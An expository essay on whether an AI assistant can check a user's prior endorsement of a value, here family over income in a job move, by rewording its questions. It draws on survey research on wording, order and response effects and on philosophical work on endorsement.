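# Rewording an assistant's questions about a user's values: can it show what the user already endorsed?

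## What would a wording check on a user's values be?

A wording check tests how firmly a person holds an answer by asking the same question in two or more wordings and comparing the answers. Survey researchers have made such comparisons for decades, because answers to opinion questions can change with the phrasing, the order of the options and whatever came earlier in the interview. They call such a change a response effect. AI assistants now face a related problem when they help with decisions about work, money and family and ask users what they value, or whether on reflection they stand behind a desire or a choice. Such a question may bring out a commitment the user already had or lead the user to form one on the spot, and the transcript can look the same either way.

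Suppose a user has an offer of a better-paid job in another city and wants help deciding. The user's parents and sister live nearby. After some talk about rent and salary, the assistant asks: "On reflection, should being near your family count for more than income here?" The user answers yes. The assistant could have asked in at least four other ways:

- With the priorities swapped: "On reflection, should income count for more than being near your family here?"
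- With "less" for "more": "On reflection, should being near your family count for less than income here?"
- As a balanced choice: "On reflection, which should count for more here, being near your family or income?"
- As an open question: "On reflection, what should count most in this decision?"

These are wording variants, versions of a question that are supposed to ask the same thing. They do so only roughly. The swapped version and the "less" version are logically equivalent, and a yes to the original commits the user to a no on both. But a no to the original does not commit the user to a yes on either, since the user may give family and income equal weight. The open question allows an answer that none of the others mention, such as a partner's career. So a consistent user does not simply repeat one word:

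| Question | User who puts family first | User who puts income first | User who weighs them equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | No |
| Priorities swapped | No | Yes | No |
| "Less" for "more" | No | Yes | No |
| Balanced choice | Family | Income | Neither option fits |
| Open question | Family, unless a third thing matters more | Income, unless a third thing matters more | Both, or a third thing |

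A user who says yes to the original and yes again to the swapped version has given two answers that cannot both be right.

### Having a desire and standing behind it

The assistant is asking for more than a report of what the user wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew the relevant distinction in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He described an addict who wants a drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. The craving is the addict's own in the sense that the addict feels it, but the addict does not endorse it. In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire should move one to act.

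The same split could occur in the job move. One user might feel a strong pull towards their parents but regard it as guilt that they should notice and then overrule. Another might feel an equally strong pull and want it to settle the matter. Both would say yes if the assistant asked whether they wanted to be near their family, but only the second endorses letting that desire decide.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that its level gives it no authority to represent the person. He looked instead to what the person judges worth doing. Because the assistant's question uses "should", it fits Watson's version at least as well as Frankfurt's, and a wording check doesn't need to settle the dispute.

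The timing of an endorsement matters more here. Frankfurt never required that people reach their second-order volitions by long thought. In his 1987 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, he argued that a person can make a desire fully their own by deciding in its favour without reservation. A user who has never compared family with income could do that in the second it takes to answer. That would be a real endorsement, but the user would not have had it a minute earlier. A prior endorsement is a commitment the user stood behind before the assistant asked about it. A constructed answer is one the user works out when asked, with no earlier commitment behind it, though it may still be thoughtful, sincere and correct.

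### Why the assistant might need to know which came first

If the user has put family first for years, the assistant can reasonably treat that priority as settled. It can look for better-paid work within an hour's drive, or point out that the new job conflicts with something the user has long cared about. If the user has only just arrived at "family first", in reply to a sentence the assistant wrote, the same steps let the assistant's wording influence where the user lives. It would be safer to treat the answer as provisional, lay out what each choice would involve, and let the user come back to it.

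The two developers whose published guidance is most relevant here both appeal to reflection. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept reliance on Claude when it takes a form "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a programmer who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case changes if the programmer has said they want to improve. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

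OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when instructions don't cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the passage most relevant to the job move. According to the passage, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email or see that a harder choice better serves "their deeper commitments". GPT can raise such considerations and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will conclude "as a decision the user has already made".

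Both standards concern what a person would endorse after thinking, whereas prior endorsement concerns what the person had already endorsed. A week of thought might lead a user who has never considered the matter to put family first. An assistant that wrote "since you have always put family first" would then be right about the user's conclusion but wrong about the user's history. OpenAI's last clause guards against one version of this error, in which the model treats its forecast as the user's decision. The job move involves a subtler version, because the user did say yes, but it is unclear how much the question influenced that answer.

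Misreading a user's values matters more when an assistant remembers what it inferred. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Spec has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. An assistant that stores "puts family before income" after one exchange may use it in mortgage advice two years later, when the user may have forgotten the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so these documents are better evidence of what developers intend than of how an assistant will behave.

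Asking fewer questions would not easily solve the problem. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, draft guidance from the research organisation Forethought, describes the model as an advisor, "not a decision-maker", that should often ask the user clarifying questions before giving any advice. That seems right for a decision like this one, but it also means that a careful assistant will ask more of the questions that might create their own answers.

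### What survey researchers do about wording

Four of the survey researcher's tools come up repeatedly in what follows.

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different version of a question. If a thousand people had offers like the user's, researchers would ask five hundred the original question and five hundred the swapped one, then compare the answers.

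Counterbalancing means varying the order of questions or options across people so that no order is favoured. Half the sample would read "being near your family or income", and the other half would read "income or being near your family".

A balanced question states both sides, or offers answers on both sides, in equal terms. The third variant above is balanced, but the original is unbalanced because it names only one of the two possible rankings and invites the user to agree with it.

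A neutral probe is a follow-up that asks for more without suggesting an answer, such as "What do you mean by that?" Interviewers have rules about which follow-ups count as neutral, and an assistant that used probes would need similar rules.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in their research review *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain why split ballots became the main instrument for questions of opinion. A factual question, such as one about someone's hourly pay, has a true answer that a researcher can, at least in principle, look up in another source. A question about whether it is a good idea for older people to live with their grown children has no such answer, so researchers used split ballots to check whether different forms of the question gave consistent results. Kalton and Schuman acknowledge that such a comparison usually cannot identify the best form of the question.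 It can alert the researcher if answers are sensitive to form, or give the researcher more confidence in them if they are not.

### The argument for the check

The proposal is to take that sense of security and apply it to a single user. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A user who endorsed a priority before the assistant asked will give the same answer in every wording.
2. A user with no earlier endorsement will build an answer from whatever is at hand, including the wording, so the answer will change when the wording does.
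3. This user's answer stayed the same.
4. So this user probably endorsed the priority before the assistant asked.

The first two premises can have exceptions. The argument still has some force if users who already endorsed a value give the same answer to a reworded question more often than users who didn't, and its strength depends on the size of that difference.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is false as a general claim about constructed answers. Someone who has never wondered whether 17 times 3 is more than 50 will work it out when asked, and will get the same result however the question is worded. The same can happen with questions about values. A user whose father has just fallen ill may never have compared family with income, yet every variant of the question will bring the father to mind, and the user will answer "family" each time. Answers can also be misleadingly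 stable because they are flattering. Kalton and Schuman note that more people tell interviewers they voted than the election returns can account for. "Family matters more to me than money" is a flattering thing to say about oneself, and so is "Money matters less to me than family." The second premise holds only for users whose answers depend on the phrasing, and how many users without a prior endorsement are like that is an empirical question.

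When the first premise fails, users with real commitments fail the check. Misunderstanding the question is enough to cause this. Kalton and Schuman describe research by Belson and Speak in which respondents had to give the proportion of their evening viewing that went to news programmes. Very few knew what "proportion" meant, and only 1 of the 246 knew how to work it out. "Count for more" is plainer English, but a user could still take it in one variant to mean how much salary to give up and in another to mean which consideration is morally weightier. Their answer would then change even though their commitment had not.

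### From groups to one person

A split ballot also measures something different from what the assistant wants to know. Each person answers only one version, so the researcher learns how two groups differ but not how any individual would have answered the other version.

If 60 per cent choose family in each half of the sample, it may be that nobody would have answered differently on the other form. But the same figures would appear if 20 per cent would choose family on both forms, 40 per cent only on the first and 40 per cent only on the second. Four people in five would then change their answer with the wording, and the changes would cancel out. More generally, if a share *p* choose family on one form and a share *q* on the other, then, leaving sampling error aside, the share who would switch is between |*p* − *q*| and min(*p*, 1 − *q*) + min(1 − *p*, *q*). With 60 per cent on one form and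 50 on the other, anything from 10 to 90 per cent of the sample could be switchers, and the experiment does not identify which people they are.

An assistant can still use results of this kind to learn which wordings tend to push people, and in which direction, but not whether this user, with this job offer, would have answered another wording differently. To learn that, it has to put more than one variant to the same person. It then loses the main protection of the split ballot, where each person answers only one variant and so can't be influenced by an earlier answer. Survey researchers call that influence carryover. A user who has just said that family comes first may say so again to look consistent, or because the first question settled the matter. Counterbalancing does not remove this problem for a single user, because it evens out order effects across many people, and one user hears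 the questions in only one order.

Four answers could also agree because the user typed them all to the same assistant in the same ten minutes, and not because they reflect the user's values. Kalton and Schuman caution that when measures of opinion line up as theory predicts, the agreement may be an artefact of the instruments, which they call a "methods effect".

The assistant has one advantage over the pollster, though. The opinion that family *should* come first can't be checked against anything outside the user, but whether the user already held it last month sometimes can, for example against a message to a friend or a similar offer that the user turned down for the same reason.

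## How do wording, order and answer options change what people say?

A change of wording can alter an answer at several points between hearing a question and replying to it. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided that interval into four stages:

1. Interpret: the person works out what the question is about.
2. Retrieve: the person brings relevant beliefs, memories and feelings to mind.
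3. Judge: the person weighs that material and arrives at a view.
4. Report: the person fits the view to the available answers, and may adjust it to look consistent or respectable.

In the job move example, the user first has to decide what "being near your family" means. It could mean living ten minutes away or close enough for a weekend visit. Then a few things come to mind, perhaps a parent's recent fall and last month's rent. The user weighs them and then has to answer yes or no.

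People with firm views can answer some questions almost without thinking, as when someone who believes that abortion is murder rejects the statement "Abortion is not taking a life." But few questions match a stored belief so closely. For the rest, Tourangeau and Rasinski argue, people draw on a sample of their beliefs, and the sample over-represents whatever comes to mind easily, which may not be what matters most to them. So a person whose beliefs are stable can still answer differently on different days. People who know and care little about the subject base their answers on cues in the situation.

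In a wording check, if the new wording changes how a person interprets the question or what they recall, they think about something else. If it changes only how they report their view, their answers may differ even though they reached the same view both times.

### Forbid and allow

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported a split ballot on free speech. One group answered the question "Do you think the government should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other group answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 75 per cent would not allow the speeches, but in the second only 54 per cent would forbid them. The two figures would have been about the same if people had treated the verbs as opposites.

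Many researchers have repeated the experiment. A meta-analysis by Bregje Holleman found that, on average, people were much readier to say no to "forbid" than yes to "allow", but the results varied so widely that some new experiments would probably show the opposite. In *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) conclude from those experiments that the size of the gap, and even its direction, varies from question to question.

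One explanation, which Hippler and Schwarz proposed in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, is that people who don't much care about a thing want neither to forbid it nor to endorse it, and so say no whether they are asked about forbidding it or allowing it. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported the idea.

Holleman instead asked whether "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude. *Agree or Disagree?* (Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues, 2011) describes the test. Random error in answers lowers the correlation between any two questions, so Holleman first corrected for it. If the verbs measured different attitudes, a forbid question would then correlate less well with an allow question than with another forbid question, but it correlated just as well. Holleman concluded that people reach the same view under either verb but translate it differently into yes or no, so the effect arises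 when they report their view.

The correlations are only indirect evidence of how people think, so Kamoen and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 28 people as they answered questions about smoking policy. Half of the reworded questions appeared in a positive form and half in a negative one, using pairs such as allow and forbid or easy and difficult. People took equally long to read both forms the first time, but they reread the negative questions and their answer options more often. They may have found it harder to match their view to an answer. This agrees with Holleman's account, though nearly all the participants were students, and equal reading times don't rule out different trains of thought.

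The leading hypothesis for why people translate their views into answers differently for "forbid" and "allow" questions was that a yes to either sounds extreme, so people with moderate views avoid it. Holleman's later article, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), reports ten experiments in which extremeness explained only part of the gap. Answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions.

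A researcher can reveal this effect by asking the question with both verbs, but someone who answers no to both may still hold a mild, steady view that a yes to either wouldn't express.

Not every pair of opposites behaves this way. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh ran twelve split ballots in which people rated a text using thirteen pairs of adjectives. For five pairs, people gave more favourable ratings when the question used the negative word. For example, they rated a text as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when the question asked how impersonal it was than when it asked how personal it was. The other eight pairs showed no consistent difference across the studies.

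### Agreeing with a statement

Questions that ask people to agree or disagree can instead push answers towards yes. More than a hundred studies have found that some people will agree with almost any statement, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005). Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence. Some people may agree out of politeness, and others because they assume that the interviewer believes the statement and knows better. Others may not be trying very hard, so they look for reasons why the statement might be true and stop once they find one.

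Researchers can test for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by giving opposite statements to two halves of a sample. For example, one half hears that individuals are more responsible than social conditions for crime, and the other half hears that social conditions are more responsible. If more people agree with the first statement than disagree with the second, some of them are probably acquiescing. Falthzik and Jolson compared positive statements with versions containing "not", for example that unit pricing is or is not beneficial to most consumers. For seven of their twelve statements, people were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative one.

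Reversing a statement with "not" introduces errors. Saris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged whether statements about numbers were true. They were wrong on 35 per cent of the statements that contained "not" and 2 per cent of the others. Disagreement can also be hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or happy all the time and find "generally" too weak.

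The usual remedy is to drop the statement and offer the possible answers directly, for example by asking how often the person is happy, from never to always. In surveys of the Dutch public, Saris and colleagues found that answers to direct questions of this kind were more reliable than agree/disagree answers. But they also note that people may acquiesce mostly when they have no opinion, and that without a statement to agree with, they might pick an answer at random. A forced choice between two positions also stops people from just agreeing, but it can't give them an opinion if they don't have one.

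### Middle options

A forced choice also leaves out anyone who stands between the two positions. Questionnaire writers can add a middle option such as "about right" or "both equally", and more people will take a middle position when one is available. Adding it affects the other answers more on some questions than on others. In an experiment by Hedges, 33 per cent of people described themselves as overweight when the choice was "overweight or not", and 34 per cent did when the options were overweight, underweight and about right.

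The position of the middle option can matter too. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) asked Americans whether divorce should be easier to obtain, be harder to obtain, or "stay as it is now". Reading the middle option last instead of second shifted the answers by 2 to 12 points, depending on the survey and the group of respondents.

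People may choose a middle option because they have weighed the question and hold a moderate view, or because they have never considered it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith looked at people whose answers to eleven questions about government spending averaged out in the middle. About 33 per cent of them had not voted, compared with 22 per cent of the whole sample. Smith took this as a hint that the group included both considered moderates and people who had answered more or less at random. The evidence is thin, because a second set of questions, on alienation, showed no such difference.

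### One-sided questions, balanced questions and counterarguments

A question can favour one side by leaving the other unmentioned. In a split-ballot experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half their sample whether, in a serious fuel shortage, there should be a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes. The other half heard the same question with "or do you oppose such a law?" at the end. Support for the law was 38.3 per cent on the one-sided version and 29.4 per cent on the balanced one. The extra words added no information, since anyone could have said no to the first version. They most likely affected what came to mind, because a question that mentions only the law makes people think of reasons for having it.

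A briefly balanced question can get nearly the same answers as one that spells out both positions. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) reports two split-ballot surveys on whether the US government was protecting citizens' rights during its war on terrorism. One version asked whether the government "is or is not doing enough", and the other spelled out both positions. In the first survey, 67.4 per cent chose "doing enough" on the short version and 66.5 per cent on the long one. In the second, the figures were 64.2 and 63.6 per cent.

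Balancing a question does not always change the answers. Schuman and Presser concluded from their experiments as a whole that it makes little difference if the question already implies that people can say no. But a review by Molenaar concluded that people choose an option more often when it is offered alone than when it is offered with an alternative. The nine-point difference in the fuel question should therefore not be expected in other questions.

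Adding a counterargument to a question does more than balance it, because it gives people a reason to choose one side. For example, "or do you oppose such a law?" could become "or would such a law be too hard on elderly people?" Krosnick and Schuman note that an argument inside a question may persuade some people to change their opinions. If someone's answer changes after a counterargument, they may have held no firm view, or they may have held one and heard a good objection. Giving an argument for each side is fairer than giving one, but no rule of phrasing can ensure that the two arguments are equally strong.

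### The order of the options

In the 1984 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, people chose the three most desirable qualities for a child to have from thirteen listed on a card. About two-thirds saw the list in one order, and the rest saw it reversed. When "honest" was third, 65.7 per cent chose it, compared with 48.4 per cent when it was eleventh. For "considerate of others", the figures were 39.5 per cent in third place and 24.9 per cent in eleventh.

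When people hear the options from an interviewer rather than read them, they tend to favour the last one. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 two-option experiments from Gallup telephone polls. On average, an option gained 2.19 points by coming last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2 per cent of the experiments, and the first option in only 1.8 per cent. The effects were larger when the question was hard to follow or the options were whole sentences.

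A common explanation for both patterns is that people often settle for the first acceptable answer they consider, and they consider it by looking for points in its favour. On a card, they usually consider the top option first. Over the telephone, the second option interrupts their thoughts about the first, and the last one is still in mind when the interviewer stops talking. On this account, the order of options affects retrieval and judgement. Unless they are using voice, an assistant's users read its questions on a screen, so they probably respond more like people reading a card than people on the telephone.

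The average shift is two points, but some shifts are large. Krosnick and Schuman asked whether America's oil would run out in about 15 years or would still be plentiful in 25. About 15 per cent of their pooled respondents chose "run out" when it was the first option, and about 28 per cent when it was the last. The order affected answers even among people who said they were very certain.

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which varies the order of the options across respondents. For the oil question, this would give an overall figure of about 21 per cent, with neither option favoured by its position. However, it corrects only the overall figure, not any individual's reply.

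### The order of the questions

An earlier question can change how people interpret a later one. The best-known example uses two questions about abortion. One asks whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she is married and doesn't want any more children. The other asks the same about a woman whose baby has a strong chance of a serious defect. Fewer people approve of abortion for the married woman if they have just answered the question about the defect.

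One explanation is subtraction. Having already approved of abortion in the case of a defect, people take the question about the married woman to be asking about everything else. If so, the drop should appear only among people who approved in the case of a defect. Smith checked:

| View on abortion for a serious defect | Approve for the married woman, asked first | Approve for the married woman, asked second |
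|---|---|---|
| Approve | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Disapprove | 19.2% | 6.4% |

The drop is 13 points in both rows, although the lower row is based on only about fifty people in each order. Smith offers two other explanations, either of which could account for the drop. The defect question may make it clear that the woman in the other question has no special reason beyond not wanting a child, which would change how people interpret that question. Or not wanting a child may seem a weak reason compared with a serious defect, which would change how people judge her reason.

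Other experiments identify the stage more clearly. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal in the US Congress. After questions about inflation, 27.5 per cent favoured it, compared with 12.5 per cent after neutral questions. People had apparently inferred from the earlier questions that the bill was an anti-inflation measure. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue and worded the question so that the issue was clear. This is good evidence that the earlier questions affected how people interpreted the later one, and it suggests that clear wording can prevent this particular problem.

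The order of questions can change people's answers even when the wording is clear. About half of respondents said the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries when that question came first. Nearly three-quarters said so when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question had apparently led people to consider fairness.

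The direction of an order effect can be hard to predict. In one study, people who had just rated their marriage were less likely to call themselves very happy overall, perhaps because they felt they had already covered the marriage. In the General Social Survey, people who had just rated their marriage were more likely to call themselves very happy overall.

A researcher can detect such effects by randomising the order of questions, though again only across a group. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that placing unrelated questions in between to prevent these effects can make them stronger. Four questions about women's rights raised support for legal abortion when the researchers scattered them among questions on other topics. People can discount an earlier question's influence if they notice it, and scattering the questions makes it harder to notice.

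### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The largest shift in answers comes from changing a label. The General Social Survey asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. Rasinski analysed split ballots from three years of the survey in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*. In 1985, 19.8 per cent of people said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 65.2 per cent said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". In 1986, the figures were 23.1 and 62.8 per cent.

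Smaller changes in wording also affected answers. In 1984, 56.5 per cent of respondents wanted more spending when asked about "law enforcement", compared with 69.3 per cent when asked about "halting the rising crime rate". The next year, 20.8 per cent wanted more spending on "assistance to big cities", compared with 45.7 per cent on "solving the problems of big cities".

Smith argues that the welfare gap arises because "welfare" makes people think of wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" makes them think of people in need. Rasinski found that wording effects were not confined to people with little education or no stable opinion, the groups that an older view says loaded phrases persuade. Rasinski argued more generally that new words often change the meaning of a question and therefore what people consider when they answer it. On this account, the effect occurs at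 interpretation and retrieval. Rasinski acknowledged having only indirect evidence of what people were thinking, and suggested asking them to describe it after they answered.

A neutral follow-up question can help show what someone meant by an answer. If someone supports "assistance to the poor" and the interviewer asks what they mean by it, they may mention food banks, pensions, or anything except a cash benefit. Their reply is an account of their thinking given afterwards, and it may leave things out. Neither "welfare" nor "assistance to the poor" need be the better measure, because people may reasonably have one opinion about a set of government programmes and another about helping the poor.

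### The same effects in the job move

The assistant's original question asked whether being near family should count for more than income. The version with the priorities swapped is also a yes-or-no question, so acquiescence could lead the user to say yes to both. Each version is also one-sided, because the first prompts the user to think of reasons to stay near their parents and the second prompts them to think of reasons to take the money. Changing "should" to "should or should not" would probably balance either question well enough, since the short form did as well as the long one in Shaeffer and colleagues' surveys.

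Users may say no to both the "more" and the "less" versions of the question, as can happen with "forbid" and "allow". A user who leans slightly towards family may say no to "more" because a yes sounds too much like a rule, and will certainly say no to "less". Someone who gives the two equal weight will also say no twice, and so may someone who has never thought about it. The pair of answers would not tell these users apart. A developer would have to test whether "more" and "less" behave like this, given how differently Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh's adjectives behaved.

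The balanced choice, "being near your family or income", gives the user no statement to agree with. But one option has to come first, and appearing first on a screen may make the user more likely to choose it, even if other users see a different order. Adding "or should they count about equally?" would let an undecided user answer honestly, but it would also make it easy for an uncommitted user to avoid choosing. Adding "or would turning down the job hold back your career?" would introduce a counterargument that the user might never have considered.

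The open question, "what should count most in this decision?", has no list of options, so it avoids most of the problems at the report stage. But it depends heavily on retrieval. The user and the assistant have just been discussing rent and salary, so money may come to mind first. Or the user may feel that money has already been covered and talk about everything else, as some people seem to do with their marriage. The assistant, rather than the user, also has to translate the answer into a priority. If the user writes "I can't leave Mum right now", the assistant must decide whether the user ranks family above income in general or is only describing this year.

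None of the variants changes the labels, but an assistant that rewords freely could easily do so. It might replace "income" with "financial security" and "being near your family" with "looking after your parents". A user with two children and no savings could rank being near family above income, but financial security above looking after their parents. The answers would look like a reversal, even though the user had answered two different questions.

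## Do strongly held views and moral judgments withstand rewording?

The first premise of the argument for a wording check is that a user who already endorsed a priority will give the same answer in every wording. Opinion researchers assumed something similar for decades. In 1944 Hadley Cantril wrote that people whose thinking on a subject was "solidly structured" would probably give the same answer "irrespective of the way questions are asked". Stanley Payne likewise argued in 1951 that an interviewer could load a question heavily on either side, but "if people feel strongly their replies should come out about the same".

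If Cantril and Payne were right, wording would sway only people who had not made up their minds, and a change in someone's answers would be a good sign that they hadn't. Krosnick and Schuman, who quote both men, found only three earlier studies that tested this assumption, and the results were inconsistent.

### Strong views in 27 survey experiments

There are good reasons to expect strong views to resist rewording. A person who loathes speeches against democracy will want to forbid them and oppose allowing them, however harsh "forbid" sounds. Someone already sure of their view has less need to look for cues in the question's wording. People who have long defended a view among friends are hard to persuade, so an argument inside a question should affect them less.

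Krosnick and Schuman tested the assumption with 27 split-ballot experiments in national telephone surveys of American adults between September 1974 and April 1984. After each question, interviewers asked everyone how strongly they felt, how certain they were, or how important the issue was to them when they voted. If the assumption was right, the gap between the two halves' answers would be smaller among people with strong views. Some experiments included two of these follow-up questions, so there were 31 tests in all.

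The gap was smaller among people with strong views in 15 tests and larger in 16. On average, it was 0.4 percentage points larger among them, which amounts to no difference.

One of the experiments, from December 1983, repeated Rugg's question about speeches against democracy. Interviewers then asked people whether they were very certain of their feelings or found the issue a difficult one to decide:

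| | Very certain | Found it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Would allow the speeches (asked about allowing) | 68.7% | 56.9% |
| Would not forbid the speeches (asked about forbidding) | 85.7% | 75.5% |
| Gap | 17.0 points | 18.6 points |

The change of verb had almost the same effect on both groups. When Krosnick and Schuman repeated the experiment the following April, this time asking how strongly people felt, the effect was 21.7 points among people with stronger feelings and close to zero among the rest. Payne would have predicted the opposite, though the two experiments differ so much that neither should count for much on its own.

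The abortion questions described earlier show how misleading one experiment can be. In August 1979, asking about a serious defect first lowered approval of abortion for the married woman by 10.1 points among people who were very certain and by 28.1 points among people who found the issue difficult. The gap between the groups seemed to strongly support the old assumption, but it was not statistically significant in any of three repetitions, where the drops were 15.1 and 17.8 points, 7.6 and 12.1 points, and 25.0 and 22.0 points. Krosnick and Schuman looked for something that set the first experiment apart, found nothing, and attributed its result to chance.

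People with strong feelings were no less prone to acquiescence either. More people blamed crime on individuals rather than social conditions when asked whether they agreed with a statement saying so than when asked to choose between the two. In one survey, the agree/disagree wording raised the share blaming individuals by 16.9 points among people who felt strongly and 9.7 points among the others. Three more surveys showed differences in the same direction. When Krosnick and Schuman pooled these surveys with the experiments on verbs and counterarguments, the shift was a statistically significant 4.5 points larger among people with strong views.

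The one exception was adding a middle option. Interviewers asked some people whether the penalties for using marijuana should be more strict or less strict, and also offered others "about the same as they are now". The extra option drew 9.5 per cent of people with strong feelings away from "more strict" and "less strict", compared with 23.2 per cent of people without strong feelings. In a second marijuana experiment the figures were 5.6 and 26.7 per cent, and in an experiment on the Vietnam War they were 5.9 and 22.8 per cent. Krosnick and Schuman's explanation is that people with strong views tend to hold extreme ones, so a middle position rarely suits them. Of the tests that remain without these three, 12 went in the expected direction and 16 went against it.

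Some of the other results support the assumption less than they seem to. When interviewers read "run out" last in the question about America's oil, the share choosing it rose by 8.9 points among very certain people and by 18.3 points among the rest. However, few of the very certain people chose "run out" in either order, so a similar effect would change their share by fewer points. The change of order multiplied the odds of choosing "run out" by about 2.4 among the very certain and 2.2 among the others, so by that measure the two groups were about equally susceptible. But a wording check depends on how many people change their answers, and fewer of the very certain people may have done so on this question.

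### Better measures of strength

A single follow-up question is a crude measure of how strongly someone holds a view, but Krosnick and Schuman doubted that this explained their results. Similar questions do predict which attitudes last and which resist persuasion, as the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White also found. And a poor measure of something real should produce a weak but fairly consistent pattern, whereas their results looked random.

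They also checked whether the wording of the main question had affected who counted as having a strong view. In two experiments, interviewers asked the same people different versions of the question several months apart and used the measure of strength from the first interview. On compulsory union membership, adding a counterargument shifted answers by 8.5 points among people who felt strongly and 7.6 points among the others. On crime, the shift was slightly larger among people with weaker feelings when the statement came first, and slightly larger among people with strong feelings when the forced choice came first. None of these differences was significant.

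Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, got a different result with a more thorough measure. They asked people several questions about the strength of their attitudes, and three weeks later tested whether earlier questions influenced their answers to later ones. On one of two issues, people with weak attitudes were significantly more susceptible to this influence. A second experiment measured how closely an attitude was tied to a person's other attitudes, and led to a similar conclusion. In a third, strength made a difference when the researchers combined many items covering several aspects of it, but not when they used a single item.

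Better measurement does not seem to be the whole answer. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, tested several measures of attitude strength, including how quickly people answered and how extreme their views were, on a range of response effects. Different aspects of strength mattered for different effects, and neither a single aspect nor a combination predicted susceptibility to all of them.

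So the researchers disagree partly because they studied different effects. Lavine and colleagues studied only the effect of earlier questions, which often influence answers by bringing certain beliefs to mind. A person with many connected beliefs on a subject may be harder to sway this way, because one more reminder changes little. The choice between "forbid" and "allow" seems to matter when people turn their view into an answer, and someone who has held a moderate view for years still has to decide whether a "yes" would overstate it. Bassili and Krosnick conclude more generally that different response effects have different psychological causes.

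None of these measures is quite what the assistant needs, because a person can be very certain of a view they formed on hearing the question. Krosnick and Schuman mention an earlier study that came closer, in which Sudman and Swensen asked people whether they had made up their minds before the interview. The order of the options had a slightly smaller effect on the answers of people who had already decided than on answers about issues people had never heard of. That difference favours the first premise, but the assistant has to make a harder distinction, because users deciding about a job have all heard of family and income, even those who have never ranked them.

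### Philosophers who already had an opinion

Moral philosophers are perhaps the people most likely to have settled views before a researcher asks, because they think about moral dilemmas for a living and many have defended a position in print. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

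Some of the questions followed an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Half the participants read this version, and the other half read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. When the first scenario they read was about saving people, 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79 per cent when it was about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

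Other questions concerned the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting the vehicle onto a side track, where it would kill one person, got an average rating of 3.2 when people read that case first, and 4.2 when they had just read about pushing someone into the vehicle's path or dropping them through a trapdoor. The rating for pushing someone changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

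At the end of the experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants who knew these problems whether they had held a stable opinion on them beforehand. Of the philosophers, 40 per cent reported a stable opinion on the trolley problem and a related principle, and 26 per cent reported one on framing effects. Order and wording affected these philosophers no less than they affected the others. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the first premise directly, and the premise fails the test.

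The result is limited because people reported their earlier opinions from memory, after giving their answers, and some may have had a stable opinion about the theory without a settled verdict on the case. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the differences it did find were in the opposite direction. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally in one order and 56 per cent did in the other, a larger gap than the 42 and 52 per cent among the remaining philosophers.

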